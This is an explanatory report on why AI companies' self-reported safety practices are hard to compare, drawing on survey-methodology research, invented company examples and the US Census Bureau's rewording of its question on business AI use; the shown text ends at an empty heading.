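# Why self-reported AI safety practices are hard to compare across organisations

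## What AI companies report about safety, and what it takes to compare the reports

Companies that build advanced AI models publish accounts of how they test those models, restrict their use and respond to accidents. They write most of these accounts themselves, and outsiders can check little of the content. Investors, regulators, journalists and researchers still compare the accounts, and some use them to grade the companies. But a reader cannot tell from the accounts alone whether two companies do the same thing, because companies can describe different practices in the same way or the same practice differently.

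In an invented example, a research group asks three AI companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, "Do you commission independent external testing?" (External testing is testing of a model by people outside the company that built it.) Alder answers yes. In the week before each launch, it pays a testing firm to spend four days typing prompts into the new model. Birch also answers yes. It pays a university laboratory for five weeks' work, lets the laboratory look inside the model as it runs, and leaves it free to publish whatever it finds. Cedar does exactly what Alder does, with the same firm, but the employee who fills in the form doubts that a firm paid by Cedar counts as independent, and answers no. All three companies answered honestly, but anyone going by the answers would wrongly rank Alder level with Birch and above Cedar.

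Real arrangements vary about as widely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the access that outside evaluators may get. With black-box access, they send the model queries and read its responses. With white-box access, they can also inspect the numbers it computes internally, and retrain it to see what it does afterwards. Their time with the model before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days; Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies and evaluators have no common framework for describing these differences, so Charnock and colleagues propose one.

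Companies also bring in outsiders for different purposes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, distinguishes assessments that confirm a company's claims from those that add an independent method or supplement the company's expertise. A company that reports using outside assessors could mean any of these. System cards, the documents that companies publish alongside new models, usually don't make clear which. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that they frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about the methods.

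### The four kinds of self-report

A self-report is an organisation's own account of what it does, which no outsider has checked. AI companies produce four kinds.

Some companies answer questionnaires from outside bodies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for instance, rests partly on a 35-question survey that five of nine companies answered. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), from the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. A language model fills in a form for each company from its public documents, and the company can then correct it or add to it.

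A reporting framework is a common set of questions that organisations answer about their practices, usually in their own words. One example is the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a G7 project that received 25 reports in its first round.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its models. The company decides which questions the framework covers and how to answer them.

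Disclosures required by law are the newest kind. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and report certain safety incidents (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The kinds overlap because a company may now be legally required to publish a safety framework that it once published by choice. A legal duty to publish does not by itself mean that anyone has checked what the company reports.

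A questionnaire of this sort is an establishment survey, in which a person answers on behalf of a business or other organisation. *Designing and Conducting Business Surveys* calls this person an informant, who describes the organisation's conduct rather than their own. Cedar answered no because of how one employee understood the word "independent".

### Who uses the reports

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, draw on decades of work in sustainability reporting to identify the decisions that different readers make. Investors decide where to put money, governments make and enforce policy, civil society organisations campaign on behalf of the people a company affects, and AI researchers plan safety and security work. The Partnership on AI, in its draft guide *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), asks companies to consider what information would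 let investors and others compare them meaningfully with competitors.

Governments may risk more than a misjudged investment. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. They expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before allowing anyone to deploy it. A government that mistook Alder's four days for Birch's five weeks would have little reason for that confidence.

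Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says she often talks to researchers at AI companies who study competitors' papers and system cards to learn how they approach problems such as monitoring. Sharing this information privately is legally and socially difficult for competitors, so they learn mainly from the public documents, which seldom give enough detail to be as useful as they could be. The general public mostly learns about the reports through rankings. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, for example, reported that Anthropic had come first in the Future of Life Institute's index with a C+, and that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral had failed.

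### Constructs and comparability

A construct is what a question is meant to measure, and one question can easily combine several without its writer noticing. The Future of Life Institute's indicator (one scored item in an index) for external testing before release covers whether independent, unaffiliated experts get meaningful access to a model before the public does. That involves at least three constructs: the testers' independence, the depth of their access, and its timing. Alder and Birch might tie on timing while Birch was far ahead on access. How they compare on independence would depend on whether payment matters and whether freedom to publish matters.

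Allison-Hope and Wallace define comparability as the use of standardised topics and formats, so that readers can follow a company over time and benchmark it against others. They distinguish it from consistency, which means using the same methods, reporting boundaries and categories from year to year. Both are useful, but Alder, Birch and Cedar answered an identically worded question in an identical format, and their answers were still misleading. This report therefore uses a stricter definition, under which two answers are comparable when any match or difference between them reflects one in the underlying practices.

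Survey researchers have had the same problem with response rates. *Standard Definitions for Establishment Surveys* (2025), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), describes how a group of US agencies examined the response rates reported by government surveys of businesses in the late 1990s. The group found that each programme calculated rates to suit its own purpose. Common definitions made it possible to compare surveys, but the agencies warned that a standardised rate might mean little to some users because businesses differ so much in size. If half the firms in a survey reply, they may employ nearly all of the industry's workers or hardly any.

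### Four reasons why answers differ

Two companies may answer the same question differently because their practices differ, because they interpret the question differently, because their answers cover different models or different parts of the company, or because one is more willing to disclose information.

A coarse question can hide the differences in practice that readers of a comparison are looking for, as happened with Alder and Birch. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO give a real example from outside safety testing. Of the companies in their data, 31 per cent claimed to have AI training programmes for staff, but only 12 per cent offered structured training with comprehensive coverage. A yes-or-no question about training would count both kinds of company the same way.

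Alder and Cedar answered differently because they read the question differently, and nearly every word of it can be read in more than one way. "Independent" might exclude any tester the company pays, or only one it owns. (On Cedar's reading, Birch should also have said no.) "Commission" might exclude a government institute that tests for free. "Testing" might or might not include an outsider's review of tests the company ran itself. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey addresses part of this problem by asking about each evaluator's financial and governance ties to the company, so that reviewers can judge independence separately from the amount of testing. Official language is not always more precise. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what this means in practice.

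Companies' answers may also describe different units. AAPOR distinguishes an establishment, generally a single location, from a firm, which may have many locations, and an enterprise, which is a group of firms. It lets researchers choose among these but insists that they start with a clearly defined unit. Otherwise one business reports for its headquarters and a few branches while another reports for everything it owns. With AI companies the unit may also be a model, or a system built around a model, and Allison-Hope and Wallace note that different readers want different units. Suppose that Alder tests only its most capable model and Birch tests every model it releases. Both can answer yes when asked whether they test their models, although Alder tests only a fraction of its product line. A company can also answer yes if it tests models before public release but not before its own staff start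 using them.

Companies sometimes dispute whether the company is the right unit to grade. Mistral, which came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, told Axios that the approach penalises companies like itself. It releases its models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so the businesses that use a model decide how to adapt it and can add the safety controls their setting requires. On this view, Mistral's customers carry out part of the practice that the index tries to grade. This is a fair point about what a company-level answer can cover, but it does not explain a low grade for things that only Mistral could do, such as publishing a safety framework.

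Willingness to disclose is the hardest of the four to separate from practice, because a reader may find nothing published whether a company withheld its safety work or never did it. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) mentions that the companies could have run tests privately. The figure is therefore good evidence of how often they publish results but weak evidence of how often they test. On a smaller scale, two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, both run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws in their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model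 Transparency Index* (2025) credits OpenAI with extensive detail about its scheme and finds that Anthropic leaves out key terms, but this difference in disclosure doesn't show which scheme works better.

Outside pressure can also change what companies disclose. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *2025 AI CIC Progress Report* (2025) describes a campaign in which investors pressed 76 companies about ethical AI; 52 responded in some way. More companies published AI principles as the campaign went on, and some acknowledged that it had prompted or hastened their decision to publish. Companies still gave few details of how they put the principles into effect. Someone comparing the published principles from before and after the campaign would see improvement but have little basis for judging whether the companies' practices had changed.

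The four reasons can also combine or cancel each other out. A company that tests thoroughly but interprets "independent" strictly may answer "no", just like a company that does no external testing at all, and the two will score the same in a ranking.

### What a sound comparison needs

Readers can treat a difference in companies' answers as a difference in practice only if they can rule out the other three reasons for it. The answers must cover the same construct, unit and period, and each possible answer must mean the same thing for every company.

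Settling the construct and the unit means deciding, before anyone replies, whether the question is about the testers' independence or the depth of their access, and whether an answer covers one named model or all of them. The period is easier to forget. Only nine of the 31 Chinese releases with a matching safety result had one by launch day, so the share of the 857 models with a result is 1.1 per cent if counted at launch and 3.6 per cent if counted at the time of the review. Company policies also change. Axios reported that, in the view of the index's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. If one company's answer about pausing dated from before such a change and a rival's from after it, a difference between the answers could reflect the timing as much as the companies.

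Comparing reports also requires a common meaning for "no" and for a missing answer. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO coded unclear or incomplete disclosures as "insufficient information", explicitly to avoid assuming that the practice was absent. They found that 12.4 per cent of companies reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. The other 87.6 per cent includes both companies without such a policy and companies whose documents left the matter unclear.

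Answers that meet these conditions could still be false, but they would be definite enough to be worth checking. Cotra judges that companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI systems are too high-level and imprecise to "verify" or "disprove". An auditor sent to confirm Alder's "yes" would find the contract with the testing firm and the record of four days' work, but would still have to decide what the question meant.

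## How an organisation arrives at an answer

An employee who fills in a safety questionnaire for an AI company may have to search records, ask colleagues and get a manager's approval before returning it. Survey researchers use the term "response process" for the steps that a person and their organisation go through between receiving a question and sending an answer. They have studied it mainly in surveys that national statistical offices send to businesses about sales, staff and assets.

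An invented company, Dogwood, illustrates how a term changes meaning as an organisation arrives at an answer. Dogwood builds AI models and employs researchers, lawyers and policy staff. An outside group asks it, "Do you complete safety testing before internal deployment?" (Internal deployment means that the company's own staff use a model, often before public release.) Dogwood gave a dozen engineers access to its latest model on 3 March, finished its safety tests on 24 March and opened the model to all staff on 2 April.

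### The steps inside one person

In 1984 the survey researcher Roger Tourangeau divided answering a question into four mental steps. A person first works out what the question means (comprehension), then gathers relevant information, usually from memory (retrieval). They decide whether that information is adequate for the question as they understand it (judgement), then choose a response, which they may edit to look better (communication).

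Suppose one of Dogwood's researchers answers alone, in two minutes. She takes "internal deployment" to mean opening a model to all staff. She remembers that the tests ended in March and the launch came in April, decides that one model is enough to base her answer on, ticks yes and leaves the comment box empty. A colleague who thought deployment began when the first engineers got access would have remembered that date, 3 March, and ticked no.

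### The steps an organisation adds

People answering a household survey can mostly rely on memory, but an informant answering for a business often needs its records, as Bavdaž, Giesen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Qualitative Testing for Official Establishment Survey Questionnaires*. In 1991 Edwards and Cantor adapted Tourangeau's steps for answering a survey question to businesses. They put record creation first, because an informant can't look up information that was never recorded, and added a step for deciding whether to rely on memory or records.

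Sudman and colleagues extended Tourangeau's four steps in 2000, and two of them, Willimack and Nichols, set out the full model in *A Hybrid Response Process Model for Business Surveys* (2010). Before anyone reads the question, the business has recorded some things and not others, chosen someone to answer, and given the request a priority. The four steps follow, and then someone with authority releases the answer. The model grew out of visits to 30 large US companies in 1998 and 1999. The researchers chose the companies by judgement and asked mostly about numerical data, and they leave open whether the model fits smaller firms or non-numerical questions. Safety questionnaires ask many non-numerical questions, so the model is more useful for identifying where misunderstandings can enter than for estimating how often they do.

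*The multidimensional integral business survey response model* (Bavdaž, 2010) separates the individual level from the business level. As *Not Willing, Not Able* (Giesen and Hak, 2013) describes them, individuals understand the question, retrieve information, judge it and respond, while the business organises the work, supplies the information systems and authorises the result. Their experience of one survey can also affect how they answer the next.

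### What the company has on record

The 30 companies kept data to manage the business, satisfy regulators and follow accounting standards. Many could not look up a site's county, although the census form asked for it. Communications, finance and transport companies did not divide revenue among their sites because their managers had no use for the figure.

A company may also have several records of the same thing. *Sources of Measurement Errors in Business Surveys* (Bavdaž, 2010) describes how 28 Slovenian businesses completed a quarterly trade survey. A month's sales could appear in invoices, in a commercial database, in the general ledger, and in reports to directors or the tax authority. These records differed in detail and reliability, so an employee who chose one also decided, perhaps without noticing, what "sales" meant.

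At Dogwood, the researchers log each test against a version of the model, and the IT department logs when each employee gets access. Nobody logs a date for "internal deployment", so whoever answers will have to work it out from other records, which could support either 3 March or 2 April.

### Who answers, and how much they care

The business, not the survey organisation, decides who answers a survey. In most of the companies that Willimack and Nichols visited, accountants in a financial reporting group filled in the form, and many of them had held their posts for no more than a year or two. Some managers gave the form to a new employee as training.

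A questionnaire often passes through several people. In one large Slovenian business, a head in the sales department copied it to accounting, where two colleagues shared it, and telephoned a third colleague for the employment figures. She then got her supervisor's signature as a formality. In other businesses, some employees forwarded the questionnaire with its instruction booklet, while others sent a single copied page or pasted a question into an email. Some told their colleagues only what they thought the question meant. Bavdaž therefore reserves the word "respondent" for people who have seen at least the question itself, and calls the rest data providers. A data provider can give an accurate answer to a different question from the one in the survey.

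Dogwood's form goes to a policy analyst, who messages the head of research: "We always test before staff get a new model, right?" The analyst has left out the word "complete" and changed "internal deployment" to "staff get a new model", and the head of research has never seen the original question.

How carefully an employee answers a request depends partly on its priority. Financial reporting staff in the 30 companies put requests from management and investors first, followed by annual reports and legally required filings. Government statistical surveys came fifth out of six, and other requests from outside government came last. A voluntary safety questionnaire from a non-profit group would belong in that last category, though a company that expects a published grade may answer it more carefully than a retailer would answer a trade survey.

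When an organisation gives a questionnaire low priority, its answers are less accurate. In an evaluation of a long Dutch business survey, Giesen and Hak went through ten completed forms with the people who had filled them in. They found that 23 per cent of the items were wrong, either because the figure was incorrect or because an item that applied had been left blank. Ten forms is a small sample, and a single misreading can make several items wrong. They also found that lack of time or motivation caused problems at almost every step, from the choice of a poorly informed respondent to careless reading and a failure to check the result. Several respondents made very rough estimates because working out the right number seemed too much trouble.

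### Reading a question through the rules of one's trade

The people in these studies were often well qualified, but their training could mislead them. Most of the reporters Willimack and Nichols met were certified public accountants, who read survey questions in light of US accounting rules. When they were unsure what an item meant, they assumed the accounting definition, which was a sensible guess for most Census Bureau questions.

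Companies answering the same survey can follow different rules about which parts of their business to include. One example is a quarterly US Bureau of Economic Analysis survey of companies that are at least 10 per cent foreign-owned. The survey excludes foreign operations, but accounting rules normally require a US company to combine its accounts with those of every business in which it has a majority stake, at home or abroad. *From Start to Pilot* (Tuttle, Morrison and Willimack, 2010) describes several respondents who included their foreign operations anyway, following their professional training. An insurance company followed its regulator's rules instead, and so left out a subsidiary with $2 billion in assets.

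Respondents also misunderstood the term "foreign parent". The Bureau means the company that directly owns the US business, but several respondents at large multinationals named the company at the top of the ownership chain, because decisions were made there. The Bureau had printed its definitions in small type, away from the questions, and respondents tended to skip them. One man explained in detail how he had completed a section on "foreign affiliates of the foreign parent", then read the heading, apparently for the first time, and asked what such an affiliate was.

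People with the same training confidently made the same mistake because a familiar definition gave them no reason to look for another. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is its published safety framework. Suppose that Dogwood's framework defines deployment as making a model available to customers or to all staff. The head of research helped write that definition and uses it every week, so when she reads the analyst's message, she thinks of 2 April and answers yes. A rival with the same timetable, whose framework counts access by any employee outside the training team as deployment, would answer no.

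Such a reading can persist when a survey is repeated. Bavdaž found in *The Response Process in Recurring Business Surveys* (2006) that many respondents glanced over the new form for changes and then worked from the previous one, hardly reconsidering what the questions meant. Many also took the statistical office's silence about earlier answers as approval. One respondent had reused the same percentage breakdown round after round, and got significantly different results after recalculating it only because a researcher was coming to visit. Companies could likewise misread a question in an annual safety survey once and repeat the resulting answer for years.

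### From a reply to a released answer

When the person filling in the form asks a colleague for information, the colleague also has to understand, retrieve, judge and respond. Willimack and Nichols describe this as a second round of the process within the first. Dogwood's analyst now has a "yes" about one launch, from someone who was thinking of company-wide access, and decides that it will do for a question about the company's models in general.

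Large businesses make similar judgements when their records fall short. The 30 companies tended to estimate a missing figure rather than leave a blank, for example by dividing revenue among sites in proportion to payroll, and the Census Bureau did not always know they had done so. The answer format can also hide detail. A yes-or-no box on a safety questionnaire is far coarser than the whole-number percentages the Bureau wanted, but one company objected even to those, because its revenue was so large that a share it had to report as zero was still a substantial amount of money.

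Many of the large US companies had someone with authority check the form before submitting it. These reviewers compared the figures with annual reports and filings to the financial regulator to keep the company's reporting consistent, which also helped catch arithmetic errors. In the Slovenian businesses, many respondents signed the form themselves or got a signature from someone who had not checked it.

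When an answer is in words, checking it for consistency can remove information. Dogwood's analyst, to be safe, has added a comment that a few engineers had early access. The company's lawyer sees that the published framework doesn't count this as deployment, and worries about two definitions circulating. She replaces the comment with a sentence from the framework: "We complete safety testing before deployment." The sentence is true under the framework's definition, and nobody at Dogwood has tried to mislead anyone, though companies do sometimes make their answers misleading on purpose. The outside group records a yes and cannot know that a dozen people used the model for three weeks before the tests were finished.

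### Different words for similar work

Dogwood's employees at least share a framework, but people who do similar work in different industries may not share even the basic vocabulary. *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024), a study commissioned and published by the UK government, examines the language of AI assurance, the government's term for making sure that AI systems function and are used as intended. It reports a survey of 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries, along with 30 interviews.

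No single name for this work dominated. Among respondents, 28 per cent used "AI governance", 26 per cent "AI quality assurance" and 25 per cent "AI risk management". The government's term, "AI assurance", was about twice as common in manufacturing (21 per cent) as in financial services (10 per cent). Financial firms preferred "AI risk management", which 30 per cent of them chose, compared with 16 per cent in media, marketing and public relations. An interviewee from a bank found "AI assurance" too vague and explained that risk management was already a large part of what banks do, with AI a small part of it.

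The risks that interviewees had in mind also differed by industry. Those who worked on self-driving vehicles talked about physical safety, while those in finance and recruitment talked about bias and fairness. A carmaker and a bank could both truthfully answer yes to a question about "AI risk assessment" even though they had examined entirely different risks.

Only half of the respondents thought that "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" had different meanings, and those who explained the distinctions drew them differently. One respondent defined an audit as a test by a third party, and said that companies could do testing and assessment internally. Another said that testing comes before a tool's release, and audits and assessments come afterwards. If a company pays an outside firm to probe a model the week before launch, the work is an audit under the first definition, because an outsider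 does it, but testing under the second, because the model isn't out yet. On a form with separate boxes for "external audits" and "pre-release testing", the two respondents would give different answers about the same contract.

Newer terms were often unfamiliar. Almost everyone (98 per cent) knew of risk assessment, but only 35 per cent knew of red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. This has little bearing on the companies that build the most advanced models, whose safety staff use the term daily. It matters more for broad surveys such as the one by Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, which covers thousands of companies, most of them in other lines of business. An informant who does not know the term may answer no even though the company's security team does red teaming under another name.

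According to BCS's *What is AI assurance*, respondents broadly supported a tool for translating between these vocabularies, and the government later planned one. The experience of Tuttle and colleagues suggests that a glossary may not be enough by itself. The foreign-ownership survey also had careful definitions, but they were in a place where respondents seldom looked.

### When two people answer for the same organisation

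If so much depends on who answers, two informants from one organisation should often disagree. Researchers can rarely check this, because a business normally returns only one form. But when the US Census Bureau surveyed manufacturing plants about their management practices in 2010, it mistakenly sent reminders to some that had already replied. At about 500 plants, a different manager then filled in the form as well, within three months of the first.

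Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019), in *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?*, used these pairs to estimate how much of the variation in scores was error. Each plant's score averaged 16 answers about matters such as production targets, bonuses and how often the plant tracked its performance, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the two managers' errors are independent of each other, the correlation between their scores is

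true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance).

The correlation was 0.55, so about 45 per cent of the variation in scores was measurement error. A second method, based on how well the scores predicted a plant's output, gave a share of about half. In an earlier survey that repeated its interviews by telephone, the share was 49 per cent.

Assuming the errors follow a bell curve, two managers of the same plant would differ by about 0.13 on average. The gap between a plant a quarter of the way up the ranking and one three-quarters of the way up was only about 0.22. These were favourable conditions. The law required an answer, the questions concerned everyday matters on a single site, and the Census Bureau had spent two years developing the form and testing it on likely respondents. Averaging 16 answers also removes some of the noise in any single answer.

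The 45 per cent covers every kind of error, including ignorance, haste and clerical mistakes, and Bloom and colleagues do not separate out the part that comes from reading a term differently. Their method also misses any misreading that both managers share, because their answers then agree and the calculation counts the mistake as a real feature of the plant. It would have found no error among the accountants who consolidated worldwide.

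There is less evidence about AI from inside companies, but *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) describes one case. Between July and September 2026, a member of staff at a software company interviewed colleagues in eleven teams about how they used AI tools. Ten of the teams had comparable forms, and the share of people who rated their use at 4 or 5 on a scale of 0 to 5 ranged from one in five to five in seven. Those differences may well be real, since teams do different work. The eleventh team's share was far higher, at 31 of 33, but its form labelled the scale differently. A 5 meant roughly "several times a day" on that form and "most working days" on the others, so Verì keeps that team's results separate.

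The answers about policy are harder to explain by differences in work. The interviewer asked 65 people whether they knew of any policy on AI tools and data handling. Forty-one knew of none, 18 were aware of one but unclear about the details, and six said that they knew the policy and followed it. Frequent users were hardly better informed, with 31 of the 36 unaware or unclear. The study does not establish whether the company had a policy. If it had one that covered everybody, 41 of the people asked did not know about it, and if it had none, 24 were wrong to think it did. If an outside body had sent this company a form asking "Do you have a policy on the use of AI?", the answer would have depended on which employee filled it in.

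## Cognitive pretesting, and what it changed in a survey of business AI use

The outside group that surveyed Dogwood never learned about the engineers' early access to the model. It might have found out if it had shown the draft question to someone like Dogwood's analyst before sending the survey, and asked what counted as internal deployment. The analyst knew about the early access and thought it worth a comment.

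In cognitive pretesting, survey researchers interview likely respondents about how they understand and answer draft questions before using the questions in a survey. The method came out of work in the 1980s that applied cognitive psychology to survey errors, and statistical offices now regard some pretesting as indispensable for new or changed questions. One well-documented case is the US Census Bureau's pretesting of questions about business use of AI. The interview plan and script are public, and the Bureau has since reworded its main question on the subject twice.

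### How the interviews work

Researchers have to decide what each question should measure before they interview anyone, because otherwise they can't tell whether a participant has misunderstood it. For Dogwood's question, they would have to decide whether giving a dozen engineers early access counts as internal deployment.

Cognitive pretests use few participants. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong, in *Cognitive Interviewing*, cite guidance of five to 15 interviews per round and recommend at least two rounds. They prefer a few careful interviews to 50 perfunctory ones. Researchers choose participants for variety, to hear as many different readings of a question as possible. For business surveys, Bavdaž and colleagues advise starting with variety in size, industry and organisational complexity. Ideally, researchers continue interviewing until they stop finding new problems.

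Participants answer the draft question and explain how they reached their answer. Some researchers ask them to think aloud as they work. This shows the reasoning as it happens, but can take too long when someone has to search company records. Others use probes, which are follow-up questions such as "what would you include in this answer?" Probing after every question may distract participants from reading the form as they normally would, while waiting until the end relies on their memory. Researchers can also combine the techniques by watching someone fill in the form while thinking aloud, then asking about whatever remained unclear.

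The U.S. Census Bureau's draft *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (23 December 2024) lists general probes that an interviewer can use with any question. "In your own words, what is this question asking?" checks whether respondents understand the question. "How did you arrive at this number" shows whether they guessed or calculated it. The most useful probe for safety questionnaires may be "Specifically, what would you include in this answer? What would you exclude?" Alder and Cedar had the same contract with the same testing firm but gave opposite answers about "independent external testing". This probe would have shown that Cedar's employee excluded firms the company pays, while Alder's included them.

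To analyse the interviews, researchers summarise each one and compare the summaries, first across all participants and then across groups, such as small and large businesses. Bavdaž and colleagues recommend sorting the problems by the step at which they arose as well as by question. If people have trouble with a definition in one question and miss an instruction in another, the page layout may be hiding both. Researchers can't estimate from a dozen interviews how common a misreading is, but they can learn that it exists and what wording leads to it.

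Researchers seldom learn from the interviews exactly how to fix a question. They have to devise a new wording themselves, and it can confuse people in new ways, so they test it in another round. A change that helps one group can also make its answers harder to compare with another group's. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong warn of this problem in surveys that cover several countries.

### What changes when the respondent is a business

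Someone answering for a business often has to consult records or colleagues, so the interviewer also has to find out where the answer would come from. The Census Bureau's interviewers were to ask after nearly every question whether the participant would need to check records or contact anyone else, and if so, which records or people. If no records exist, better wording won't help much. At Dogwood, nobody logs a date for internal deployment, so the group would have needed to ask about something the company does record, such as the day each employee got access.

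The interviewer may also be talking to the wrong person. Under the Bureau's script, the interviewer ends by asking participants whether they were the best person to answer and, if not, the job title of someone who would have been a better fit. If most participants named their head of IT, the Bureau would have reason to address the form to heads of IT instead. Dogwood's analyst would presumably have named the head of research.

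When several people contribute to an answer, an interview with one of them covers only part of the process. Bavdaž and colleagues recommend visiting the business, watching people complete the actual form, and comparing what different employees say about it. They note that respondents often can't foresee the trouble they will have with a question until they start answering it. The Census Bureau planned to interview by telephone or video call, so it had to ask participants what they would have done without an interviewer. A participant might sincerely say that he would consult a colleague, but then return the real form without asking anyone.

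Interviewers need to know the subject well enough to notice when an answer makes no sense, but specialists may be tempted to help. Bavdaž and colleagues note that interviewers with less subject knowledge can uncover more, because they probe further and don't coach. If an AI safety researcher explains red teaming to a puzzled participant, the researcher can no longer learn what the participant would have written without help.

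### What the Census Bureau put to the test

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers a sample of 1.2 million US businesses. The Census Bureau contacts 200,000 of them every two weeks, so it reaches each business about every 12 weeks. From September 2023, the survey asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", and gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. The Bureau added a longer set of AI questions, called a supplement, in the winter of 2023–24 and drafted a second supplement in late 2024.

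The U.S. Census Bureau's *Generic Information Collection Request* describes a plan to test the new supplement in up to 30 interviews of no more than 45 minutes, split into two rounds of 15 with time for revision in between. The stated purpose was to learn whether the questions measured "the underlying constructs of interest". The Bureau would recruit businesses from another of its surveys, giving priority to those that had reported using AI there but including a small number that had not. This suits a form mostly about how businesses use AI. But interviewers would have few chances to meet a business that uses AI without thinking of it as AI, because such a business would probably have reported no AI use in the earlier survey.

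The draft had several questions about AI use. Participants first said whether their business used AI to produce goods or provide services. They then ticked the business functions in which it used AI, from a list that included production, marketing, finance and legal work. Later they said whether employees used AI for any work-related task. A business whose staff write emails with a chatbot might answer no to the first question, tick no functions, and then answer yes to the question about employees. The interviewer would ask whether the employees' tasks were the same as those the participant had reported earlier, and how the question about employees differed from the others.

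The next question was about generative AI and named products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Interviewers were to show it even to people who had just said that employees did not use AI, and ask whether seeing it changed their answer. Some people may not connect the phrase "Artificial Intelligence" with a program they use.

The interviews ended on 20 June 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025) describes the resulting supplement. To make the concepts clearer, the Bureau replaced an earlier question about technologies and applications with two questions, one about AI techniques and one about business functions. It also revised a question about how AI affects work tasks.

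Before it interviewed anyone, the Bureau already wanted to ask about AI use more broadly. Its plan for the interviews mentioned concerns about generative AI and about uses outside production. But the plan did not change the regular question, which produces the headline figure for how many American businesses use AI.

### From 10 per cent to 17

On 17 November 2025 the Bureau also changed the regular question, replacing "in producing goods or services" with "in any of its business functions" and keeping the same four examples. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the original wording concerned production rather than simple tasks like drafting emails.

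Reported use had climbed slowly to about 10 per cent by the autumn of 2025, and under the new wording it was 17 per cent. Nearly all of the jump must come from the change in wording. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that the figure had risen by only 3.9 percentage points in the year to September. A government shutdown had interrupted the survey just before the wording changed, so some of the increase could be real growth, but at that pace two months of growth would add less than one point.

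The Bureau started a new series instead of joining the two sets of figures. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* mentions a Census economist who opposed the change because it meant losing the ability to track growth since 2023. Ramp, which sells software to businesses, supported it, arguing that much American work happens in back offices.

Readers had drawn conclusions that the old figures could not support. Surveys of workers found that 35 to 40 per cent used AI on the job, while the Census Bureau was reporting that 5 to 7 per cent of firms used it, and several early papers took this to mean that AI was spreading slowly among businesses. An asset manager's chart of the old series, published in September 2025, appeared to show large companies cutting back on AI. The software developer Willison (2026) redrew that chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and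 “Super Intelligence”*. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, about 12 per cent reported using AI in September 2025, and around 30 per cent did by February 2026. Anyone who missed the break in the series would think that large companies had more than doubled their use of AI in five months.

### Why a European survey predicted 34 per cent

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) traces the initial doubts about the old wording to European figures, which looked very different. The main European survey lists eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition and image recognition, asks firms whether they use any of them for any purpose, and records the purposes. Of the European firms that use AI, only about 21 per cent use it in production, while 35 per cent use it in marketing and sales and 31 per cent in organising business processes.

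Across European countries, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. In early 2025, 7 per cent of US firms reported using AI in production. The economists applied the European relationship to that figure and predicted that 34 per cent would report using it for any purpose. By October the figure for production had reached 10 per cent, which gives a prediction of 45.4 per cent. In response to the Bureau's new question, 17 per cent of firms reported using AI for any purpose.

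The economists think the shortfall is more likely to come from the form of the question than from the European survey's exclusion of firms with fewer than ten employees, since leaving those firms out of the American figures makes little difference. The European survey's list of eight technologies may remind people of uses they would overlook when answering one general question with a few examples. The Census Bureau's own supplements support this, because their longer lists of technologies and functions produced higher rates than the regular question. Allen adds that, even with the new wording, respondents to the Census survey may take the question to mean more substantial use than other surveys cover.

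The prediction may also have been too high. It assumes that the 10 per cent who said yes to the old question were all using AI in production. If some were instead using it to write advertisements and answered yes anyway, the true figure for production was lower, and multiplying that figure by the European ratio gives a lower prediction. The ratio may be different in the United States, too.

Even under the new wording, respondents have to decide whether employees' use of AI counts as use by the business. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues on the second supplement, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in a business function, while workers in 23 per cent of firms used it for their tasks. In some firms, employees used AI although the business had not adopted it, and in others the business had adopted it but employees did not use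 it for their tasks. A respondent who considers a colleague's chatbot subscription personal can reasonably answer that the business doesn't use AI.

The figure also depends on what the Bureau counts. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raises it from 18 to 32 per cent, because large firms are more likely to use AI. Allen compares the Bureau's figure with two others from late 2025. In one survey, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI at work, and in another, 78 per cent of the labour force worked for firms that had adopted AI. All three figures can be accurate, because the first describes firms, the second workers, and the third workers' employers.

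### Misreading a question and widening it

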